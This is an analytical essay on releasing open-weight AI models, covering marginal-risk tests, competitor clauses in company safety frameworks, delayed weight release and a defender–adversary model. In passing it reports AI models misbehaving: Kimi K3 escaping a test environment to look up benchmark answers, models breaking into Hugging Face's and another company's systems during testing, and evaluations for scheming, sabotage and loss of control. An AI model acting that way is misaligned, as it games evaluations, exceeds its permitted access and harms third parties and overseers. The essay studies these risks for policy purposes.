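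METR (2025) reviewed the method externally and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. OpenAI told METR it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them. METR described o3 as close to High because it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. An outsider can therefore check that gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, but not that o3 was below the High threshold.

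METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing. Its review was narrow. It did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and it was not asked about misusers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result. This omission is serious for an open-weight model because people with no money or expertise could then download the start-up's version.

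### Thinking Machines' Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026 under a permissive licence, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, two weeks later. The company did not consider them the most capable models available. It therefore used a post-AI baseline again, asking mainly whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines' own tests had three parts, and in all three it found the results in line with those of other open-weight models. The first measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of harmful requests, including some that required the models to use tools. The third mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

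Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model detected it was being tested. Scale AI looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' rules for the model's behaviour. Handshake AI examined how the model responded to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst that the model could do after further training. From all this evidence, the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

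Its view that not advancing the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient" follows from the definition of marginal risk. Suppose a new model is as good at attacking hospitals as the best existing open-weight model, so that 9% of attempts succeed with either. If the new model is easier to use, more people may try. With 1,500 attempts instead of 1,000, successful attacks rise from 90 to 135, so the marginal risk is 45. The release would exceed the limit of 30 even though the new model is no more capable.

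Wallace and colleagues had acknowledged a similar gap in their work on gpt-oss. They treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, and said they might have missed others, such as ease of fine-tuning.

Benchmarks can't measure how many more people would attempt an attack. Uplift studies come somewhat closer because they measure how well people perform a task with a model's help. They usually compare people who have the model with people who have only internet search, so the baseline is pre-AI or nearly so. To estimate what a release like Inkling adds, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests comparing the new model with other available models instead.

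### How long a finding lasts

A developer assesses a model with the fine-tuning methods and tools available at the time, but people can keep using the weights for years. In the gpt-oss tests, most of the model's failures at hacking had little to do with its hacking skill. It misjudged time limits, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Better software around the model might correct some of these faults without changing the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm will follow, and they want developers to repeat the evaluation when circumstances change.

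A developer who repeats only the post-AI comparison could miss the change. Suppose a new tool makes every open-weight model better at attacking hospitals, so that 150 attacks a year would succeed without the developer's model and 160 with it. The marginal risk is still 10, as it was on release day, but there are 60 more successful attacks a year. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advise developers of open-weight models to consider absolute risk as well.

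The baseline also rises as developers publish stronger models. In August 2025, none of the models that OpenAI tested could get through an easy simulated network unaided. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. A developer that found "no material added risk" over existing open models in late 2026 was therefore allowing a good deal more capability than one that found the same in 2025.

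The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates the effect of the open-weight model Beam as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. Its evaluations compare Beam with twelve other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, gpt-oss-120b and Inkling. The developers of gpt-oss-120b and Inkling had used similar comparisons to justify publishing them.

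## Company rules that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has none

Before publishing their models, the developers of gpt-oss and Inkling compared them with existing open-weight ones. Some larger companies have built such comparisons into their safety frameworks, policies that define dangerous capability levels and the safeguards the company will apply at each. Under these clauses, a company may weaken promised safeguards once another developer has an equally dangerous model with less protection.

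Refusals, filters and account checks limit what people can do with a hosted model, and security measures protect its weights from theft. Both kinds of safeguard may prevent less harm once an open-weight model offers the same capability, because a criminal has less reason to bypass a filter or steal the weights.

Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, counted thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025. At least six compared their own risk with that of competitors' models, openly or by implication.

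### The clauses of 2025

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The clause applies when another company develops or releases a model that reaches either of the framework's two danger levels, "High" or "Critical" capability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards for that danger, but only if it rigorously confirms what the other company has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other company. Critics objected to the clause that same month, as Fortune (2025) reported.

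Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic added a broader clause in October 2024 and kept it in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). This clause let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

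Google's clause concerns the security of model weights. Google introduced it in 2025 and kept it in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other developer has done | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Passed a threshold, or come close to passing it, without equivalent safeguards | Made a model of similar capability public with weaker security |
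| Proof the clause requires | Rigorous confirmation | None specified | None specified |
| Limit on the reduction | Must stay more protective than the other developer | None | None |
| Public statement the clause requires | Acknowledge the change and share supporting information | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI | None |

OpenAI has to check that the added risk is low before it weakens its safeguards. Anthropic instead gave low added risk as the reason for its clause, arguing that if someone else was already creating the danger, its own contribution "would be small". Anthropic could also act on a forecast, since the other developer only had to be "on track to imminently pass" the threshold. A forecast is a poor reason to weaken safeguards, because a model that does not yet exist is not an alternative for someone seeking to misuse one.

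Meta made the comparison earlier, when it assigned a model's risk level. Under its 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, if two companies each released a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would be critical, because the attack could happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice. Microsoft and Amazon had milder versions of the test in 2025. Both considered how much a model added to existing tools, and Microsoft specifically included open-weight models among those tools.

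### What the companies changed in 2026

OpenAI's clause still seems to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it suspected that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing thresholds to rate Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December.

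Anthropic removed its clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the policy now depends more on what competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The clause was an exception to that commitment. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies do not.

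Whether competitors' safeguards affect Anthropic's own depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its present protections or better ones, regardless of competitors. For models that could automate AI research, it promises to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence of being well ahead. It makes the same promise when every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe, and in that case Anthropic will also match or exceed their precautions. If a competitor that can't make such a case catches up, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

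The new policy also has a procedure for arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. However, none of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking, so these rules offer little guidance on when to loosen a restriction imposed because of hacking risks.

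The framework Google published in April 2026 was still its newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). When Google decides whether a model's remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider the safeguards on other companies' public models. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are as capable and have few safeguards.

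But Google measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. A competitor's release can therefore reduce the safeguards a Google model needs, but it cannot bring the model below the threshold. This is more transparent than Meta's 2025 test, because the model keeps its dangerous rating and Google has to defend the weaker safeguards. Even when no competitor has a similar model, Google may also accept lower security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

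In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which defines catastrophic outcomes in three domains: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version significantly updated and more rigorous, so the "uniquely enable" test may have changed.

### Judging someone else's model

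According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to use one of these clauses has to judge that the other model has crossed the capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

A company judging whether a competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold will probably err by overestimating it. The model's developer may exaggerate its performance or use tests whose results other companies cannot compare with their own. Companies struggle to make this judgement even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections, so it applied them as a precaution. Making the same presumption about a competitor's model would be dangerous, because the company would weaken its own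 safeguards without knowing that the other model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation guards against this, if the company takes it seriously.

A company that compares its safeguards with another developer's is likely to underestimate the other developer's. Some safeguards are secret, for commercial or security reasons, and others are not visible in the model's answers. Two developers may also get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards, and that competitive pressure may bias them towards thinking theirs are better.

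Both judgements are much easier when the other model is open-weight. The company can download it, fine-tune it and run the same tests it uses on its own models, and outsiders can check the results. Judging the safeguards also takes less guesswork, because the company can assume that a determined user will remove almost all of them. The main protection that might survive is a gap in the model's knowledge, such as the one Moonshot created by removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Testing the model after fine-tuning should show how much the gap still limits what it can do.

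When a competitor's model is open-weight, OpenAI's fourth condition also requires little of a hosted model. Even modest monitoring makes a hosted model better protected than one that anyone can download and alter, so the condition would let OpenAI drop most of its safeguards. It would rarely let OpenAI publish the weights of a High model, because users could then remove that model's safeguards too. For hosted models, the limits on weakening safeguards must therefore come mostly from the other three conditions, especially the one about overall risk.

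### Would weaker safeguards add risk?

Even if a company is right about a competitor's model, lowering its own safeguards may still add risk. A threshold is a minimum, so two models can both be above it while one is far more capable. A company with the stronger model could truthfully report that a competitor had crossed the threshold and still give attackers capabilities the competitor's model lacks by dropping its own safeguards.

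Williams and colleagues therefore consider the simplest case, in which the two models are equally capable. For the total risk of misuse to stay the same, they argue, at least three conditions must hold:

- Misusers know that the other model can help them.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

Suppose 200 criminals want help with an attack, and a well-known hosted model refuses to give it. An equally capable open-weight model would help, but only 120 of them know about it and can run it. One in ten of those who get help succeeds, and nobody succeeds without help, so there are 12 successful attacks. If the hosted model's developer removes its safeguards, all 200 can get help, and the number of successful attacks rises to 20. If the 120 who can run the open-weight model do better by using both models, and 16 of them succeed instead of 12, the total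 rises to 24. Removing the safeguards would then have doubled the number of successful attacks, even though criminals could already use an equally capable model.

Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable. A misuser may not know which model is most dangerous and may use the most famous one instead. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a hosted model to an open one can take more computing power and technical work. In 2026 both conditions look more plausible for hacking than they did when the brief came out, because government institutes publish tests that show which open models are good at it, and hosting companies will run those models for a fee. Both conditions remain doubtful for less technical misusers and for dangers that get less publicity.

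The third condition is the least likely to hold, because different models tend to have different strengths. GLM-5.2, for instance, was as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking exercises but did worse on long simulated attacks. An attacker could look for flaws with the open model, then carry the intrusion through a network with the closed one if its safeguards were gone. Before deciding that a second unprotected model adds nothing, a company should have testers use the two together.

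A second model with weak safeguards may add little to the risk of misuse, because a misuser needs only one model that will give a dangerous answer. Accidents are different because they harm ordinary users who weren't looking for anything dangerous, such as someone who gets bad medical advice or whom a chatbot encourages in a delusion. The number of accidents therefore rises with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. If weak safeguards cause one serious injury per million users a year, a competitor with 5 million users causes five. If a company with 100 million users then copies the competitor's safeguards, the total rises to 105.

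Autonomy risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, also add up across models. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. With two such models whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one causes such an event is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The true figure could be higher, because escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

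Google's framework lists competitors' safeguards as a factor in accepting misuse risk, but not in accepting the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model itself works against human control. For the protection of weights, though, Google allows a comparison with other companies' security for both kinds of risk. OpenAI's clause covers every danger in its framework, including AI that improves itself, although the condition about overall risk should almost always prevent weaker safeguards for that danger.

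A company that is right 80% of the time on each of the three judgements, with independent errors, would be right on all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The likely errors are overestimating the other model's capabilities, underestimating its safeguards, and missing some of the harm that the company's own change would add. Each of these errors favours weaker safeguards.

### The case for having a clause

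A safeguard continues to burden legitimate users even after it stops preventing harm. Suppose a filter prevents ten attacks a year and wrongly blocks 20,000 requests from security staff testing or repairing their own systems. An equivalent open-weight model then appears, and nine of the ten attackers switch to it. The filter now blocks 20,000 legitimate requests for each attack it prevents, up from 2,000. A company that cannot loosen the filter at that point is protecting its record more than the public, partly because some of the blocked requests might have helped defenders against the attackers who switched.

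Companies also worry about falling behind competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research. This concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for any company that wants to continue. It is a clearer argument for staying in the market than for removing a particular safeguard, since a company can often compete with its safeguards in place.

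Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also mention that similar reasoning does occur in virus research, where people may consider the risk added by another laboratory fairly low if several already work with the same virus. The airline comparison fits accidents better, since the airline's own passengers would bear the extra risk. The virus example is closer to misuse, which depends on whether somebody can already get the dangerous thing elsewhere.

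Weakening a safeguard could also create legal problems. A company that had recognised a risk and added a safeguard, then weakened it, would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. It might be liable even if it showed that a competitor's model could have caused the same harm. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where the exposure from any two would have been enough to cause his illness. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have fallen ill whatever precautions it took, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

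On balance, a written clause is better than none if it has conditions like OpenAI's. A company under pressure can rewrite a voluntary policy, but with a clause, outsiders at least know in advance what the company must prove and disclose. The conditions would be stronger if someone outside the company had to confirm that they had been met, and if the clause applied only to misuse, since a competitor's carelessness rarely justifies accepting more accidents or a greater chance of losing control. Williams and colleagues fear that one company abandoning its safeguards could still start a race to the bottom.

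No company is publicly known to have lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. Williams and colleagues describe no such case up to October 2025, and Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones press on, "has not yet arisen". In 2026, OpenAI instead required stronger safeguards for Astra, and Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September. But only OpenAI's clause requires the company to announce that it has lowered its safeguards, so Google could adjust its security under its own clause without outsiders learning of it. Under a test like Meta's in 2025, a model that already had an equal elsewhere would never have reached the critical level, so there would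 have been no reduction to announce.

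## Releasing weights after a delay

A company that uses a competitor clause changes its safeguards after a rival has changed the situation. A developer can also plan for that situation at launch, by keeping the weights for now and undertaking to publish them later. This is delayed release, and it takes three forms:

- **A fixed date:** the developer names a day in advance and publishes the weights then.
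- **A successor:** the developer publishes an old model's weights once its next model is available.
- **A condition:** the developer publishes the weights once a particular thing has happened, such as testers finishing their work or software makers repairing the flaws that the model found.

Outsiders can easily check whether a developer released weights on the promised date, but the date is only a guess at how long preparations will take. Waiting until a successor model is out protects the developer's sales, since most paying customers will have moved to the newer model, but the timing then depends on product plans. A release condition can be based on the risk itself, though somebody has to judge whether the developer has met it, and the weights stay private until they agree that it has.

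### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It could write several coherent paragraphs, which was unusual at the time. OpenAI immediately published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and held back three larger ones. It published the version with 355 million parameters in May and the one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). That was 264 days after the announcement.

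OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that publishing in steps gave the company time to study each version before releasing a larger one. They also hoped that other researchers would work on countermeasures in the meantime, and that the public would become a little more suspicious of what it read.

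OpenAI worked out much of this along the way. It first withheld the larger versions, and began to call the process a "staged release" in May, as MIT Technology Review reported. In August, OpenAI expected to publish the full model within a few months unless misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a finding by a research partner changed its plans.

Four research groups studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more willing to publish it. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI monitored online forums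 and found discussion of spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was building tools for either.

Work on detecting machine-written text went less well. In August, OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. By November, its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. If a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts will therefore be human-written. OpenAI published the weights anyway and advised people to combine detectors with human judgement and information about a text's source.

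By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy would no longer work because OpenAI had already described the method and released smaller versions.

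By November, other developers had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI still kept to its plan because it wanted to give future developers an example of a complete staged release. In its last weeks, the restriction therefore served mainly to test this way of publishing models.

OpenAI concluded that coordination between developers was difficult but possible, and that staged release and sharing models with partners would together probably be a foundation of responsible publication. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but that result is hard to interpret. The smaller versions may never have been very dangerous or, as OpenAI acknowledged, skilled groups may have misused them without anyone noticing. The comparison of credibility scores is a firmer result of the delay, because it gave OpenAI a reason, based on measurements, to think that the final step would add little.

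### Hosted first, weights later

The term "staged release" has since become vaguer, as the post *Staged release* notes. With GPT-2, it meant publishing weaker versions first. Several developers now offer the complete model as a hosted service and publish its weights later.

| Model | First public use | Weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | About 4 months |
| Grok 2.5 | 2024 | August 2025 | About a year |
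| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 | Apparently still unpublished in summer 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 or 17 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 10 or 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |

Moonshot used fixed dates for both Kimi models. Reports date Kimi K3's launch to 16 or 17 July, ten or eleven days before its weights were released. The British and American institutes had time for some testing, and they published their joint evaluation of the model's hacking ability four days before the weights came out. But the British institute planned to put Kimi K3 through its standard comparison only once the weights were public, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. Neither institute had the power to postpone the release. Constantin reported that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment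 to look up a benchmark's answers online. The weights were already public by then, so Moonshot could no longer correct that behaviour in the copies people had downloaded.

Moonshot also had a commercial reason to keep the delay short. Within three days of launching Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own machines and make it more widely available than Moonshot could alone.

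Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to avoid extending what freely available models could do. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that data solved 90.5% of tasks, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, and the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Removing the data put Kimi K3.1 Pro below an existing open model that it would otherwise have beaten, at least on this test. Moonshot announced these results on 23 October, so it had finished this work before the twelve-day delay began.

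Hosting a model first can also reveal a problem before the weights are released. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to the public through an API on 9 July 2026 and plans to publish the weights of a later version, 1.2. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during outside testing and altered another company's systems. Meta has not yet given anyone the weights, so it can still act on what it learned. Tech Policy Press argues that Meta should test version 1.2 as rigorously as the hosted version.

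In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss until it had run additional safety tests, according to the Centre for Future Generations. It published the weights in August. People have since uploaded hundreds of versions with the refusals removed, so OpenAI was right to test how dangerous the model would be in that state. Z.AI also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in 2026.

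Elon Musk's company xAI has mostly followed a successor rule, publishing an older Grok model after a newer one has proved stable. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5, under a licence that one engineer criticised for "anti-competitive terms". Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reported that Musk also promised to release Grok 3 "in about 6 months". Under the successor rule alone, xAI had no reason to wait, because Grok 4 was already on the market.

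Musk was asked in February 2026, when the promise fell due, whether xAI would open Grok 3, and he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly (2026). About a year after the original promise, Reddit users were still complaining that the model had not appeared, though the only evidence for this is a summary of their discussion, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. If they were right, xAI broke its one promise with a deadline, although it had kept looser promises to open older models. Musk had not said what xAI had to finish before publishing Grok 3, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had met a real obstacle or lost interest.

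### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but did not publish the code or weights. Researchers could use it on a free website for non-commercial work, up to a daily limit, but could not see how a protein would bind to a new drug they had designed. Hundreds of scientists objected that they could not properly check or build on the paper. Google DeepMind then promised to make the model available to academics within six months.

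It kept that promise on 11 November 2024, 187 days after the paper. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to apply for the weights, and companies still could not use them. Google DeepMind had consulted experts on biological risks, but it also openly wanted to protect the drug-discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, and more time would not remove that commercial motive.

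Other groups developed their own models without waiting for AlphaFold 3's weights. Baidu released HelixFold3, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 3, in August 2024, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. In November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1 under a licence that allowed commercial use, which made it more useful to drug companies than AlphaFold 3's own release.

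In this case, as with GPT-2, the developer published a description of its method at the start of the delay, which helped others build a substitute. A developer that publishes its method but withholds its weights should expect the delay to lose much of its effect within months. Keeping the method secret as well would keep the delay effective for longer, but other scientists would be unable to check the work.

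### Proposals for a set delay or margin

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) make the most exact proposal for a deadline. In *Position*, they want governments to require developers of restricted frontier models to publish a small copy, or "analog", one to three months after deploying the original. The developer would train the analog on the same data and on the large model's answers. It would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, or 14 billion to 140 billion for a model the size of Kimi K3. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000.

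The delay gives the developer time to add safeguards and check that the analog will not help people misuse or copy the large model. The three-month limit ensures that safety researchers get the analog while the large model is still new. But the proposal works only if their findings also apply to the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers transferred methods for steering a model's behaviour to models at most about eight times larger. Under the proposal, the large model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its analog.

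Clark describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, for a delay before any kind of release. Developers would give a new US standards body up to 30 days to test their models for dangers to national security, voluntarily at first and later by law. For open weights, this review is especially useful before release because the developer can still act on everything the testers find. Özcan and colleagues would tie the release of weights to demonstrated safety rather than a set number of days.

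Another approach is to publish weights once a model trails a reference point. In July 2026, the Washington Post reported that US officials and companies were discussing rules that would use the leading Chinese open models as that reference. American open models that did not exceed them might be released sooner. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* (2026) cautions that the public evidence for this plan is thin. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had left open models out of its testing framework.

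Under a strict version of this rule, an American developer could never publish the best open model, because it would have to wait for a Chinese open model to match its own. If China adopted the same rule with American open models as its reference, neither country's developers could be the first to release a more capable open model.

OpenAI has already applied an informal margin between open and closed models. It approved gpt-oss partly because the model trailed closed ones, including GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that habitually keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism".

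Keeping open models behind closed ones has a safety rationale. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and argues that, if the closed models are under control, people could use that time to identify dangers and prepare. The benefit depends on people doing this work, because a hacking model six months behind the frontier can find as many flaws in unrepaired software as it could when it was new.

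Lambert (2026) argues in *6 months to live for open models* against delays that only one country imposes. If the United States held back a model that people could still download in China, criminals would get it anyway and law-abiding American companies would go without. This is a good objection to delaying a model that is already public elsewhere, but it has less force when the developer holds the only copy.

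### What vulnerability deadlines are for

Software security researchers have long used delays of this kind. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and sets a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for such flaws, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix by then, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, though it first allows a short extension if the fix is nearly ready. When attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

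This delay gives the maker time to write the repair, then gives users time to install it. Any delay on weights can be tested by asking who must finish what before it ends. If the danger is hacking, software maintainers might have to repair the flaws that the model found. If the danger is biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order might have to improve their screening of customers and sequences. These jobs take different amounts of time, so a single standard delay for all models makes little sense.

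Suppose a restricted model finds 1,200 serious flaws in widely used programs, and maintainers can repair 40 a week. After a twelve-week delay, they will have repaired 480, and anyone who downloads the weights can use them to look for the other 720. For all the flaws to be repaired before release, the developer would have to wait 30 weeks or help the maintainers work faster. Users would still need time to install the repairs.

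Commey compares a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a model before the public, to a vulnerability deadline. The window gives them a head start only if their protection is in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. His model of this window, covered in the next section, leaves out leaks by the selected defenders. Leaks can happen quickly. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked within 12 days, according to Solaiman.

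The comparison with software flaws has limits. One software maker can usually repair a flaw, whereas a model may find flaws in thousands of programs whose maintainers never agreed to any deadline. Installing the repair also ends the danger from that flaw, but the model can still find others.

Missing the deadline also has different consequences. Project Zero's threat to publish puts pressure on a company that can fix the problem, whereas a threat to publish weights pressures nobody in particular, and the public bears the harm if defenders are late. A short extension is therefore safer than automatic publication when the task is unfinished. The developer should have to say what remains to be done, who is doing it and when it will decide again, or the extension could become as open-ended as the wait for Grok 3.

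Project Zero's seven-day rule is a useful model if an open equivalent appears early. Once attackers have the capability, secrecy protects people less, and defenders need help sooner. The developer should then give defenders access earlier than planned, which it can do through a monitored service without publishing the weights.

Someone also has to judge whether the task is finished. OpenAI chose GPT-2's outside testers and decided alone when the delay should end. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access, so that testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it. Such a board could also confirm that repairs are in place, but it could not make anyone do them. Many maintainers of widely used software are volunteers, so a developer waiting for their repairs may have to pay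 for the work.

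## Whom a delay holds back: a worked model

Commey uses equations to model the race between defenders and attackers and to compare four ways of releasing an AI model that helps both. He ranks the four by their effect on society, not by the developer's profit.

### Three groups and four policies

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute if the developer withholds the weights. Opportunistic misusers won't look for one, and will attack only when a capable model is cheap and easy to get. The defenders are the many companies, public bodies and volunteer maintainers who would use the model to protect software. They often lack the adversaries' other ways of getting a capable model. A volunteer maintainer, for example, is unlikely to steal weights or buy access under a false name.

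Nobody knows how long a group will need to find a substitute, so Commey treats the time as random. He assumes that a group still without one is equally likely to find it in any given week, however long it has been looking. Sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ_S per year, and defenders at a rate of λ_D. For a group with rate λ, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

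In Commey's main example, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70. Adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. After one year, adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and defenders 50%. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates of those routes add up. Adversaries who could steal the weights at a rate of 0.25 or find a foreign equivalent at a rate of 0.70 would have a total rate of 0.95.

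The table shows the values Commey assigned to the four policies. The units are arbitrary, but the last three columns share a scale.

| Policy | Defensive reach | Opportunistic misuse per year | Other benefits per year | One-time loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access, hosted or gated | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Defender-first window, then public release with safeguards | 0.48, then 1 | 0.02, then 0.24 | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.38, postponed |
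| Immediate public release with safeguards | 1 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Immediate public release with minimal restrictions | 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Defensive reach represents how widely defenders take part, and the one-time loss represents the lasting harm of being unable to recall the weights. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries strip out the safeguards at once. In the model, the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, but they make defenders 13% less effective.

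### When restriction favours adversaries

Commey's first result is that, under restriction, sophisticated adversaries get more use of the capability than defenders do exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. He measures use over the whole future, discounting later use at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A group that must first find a substitute gets, on average, a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the value of having the capability from day one.

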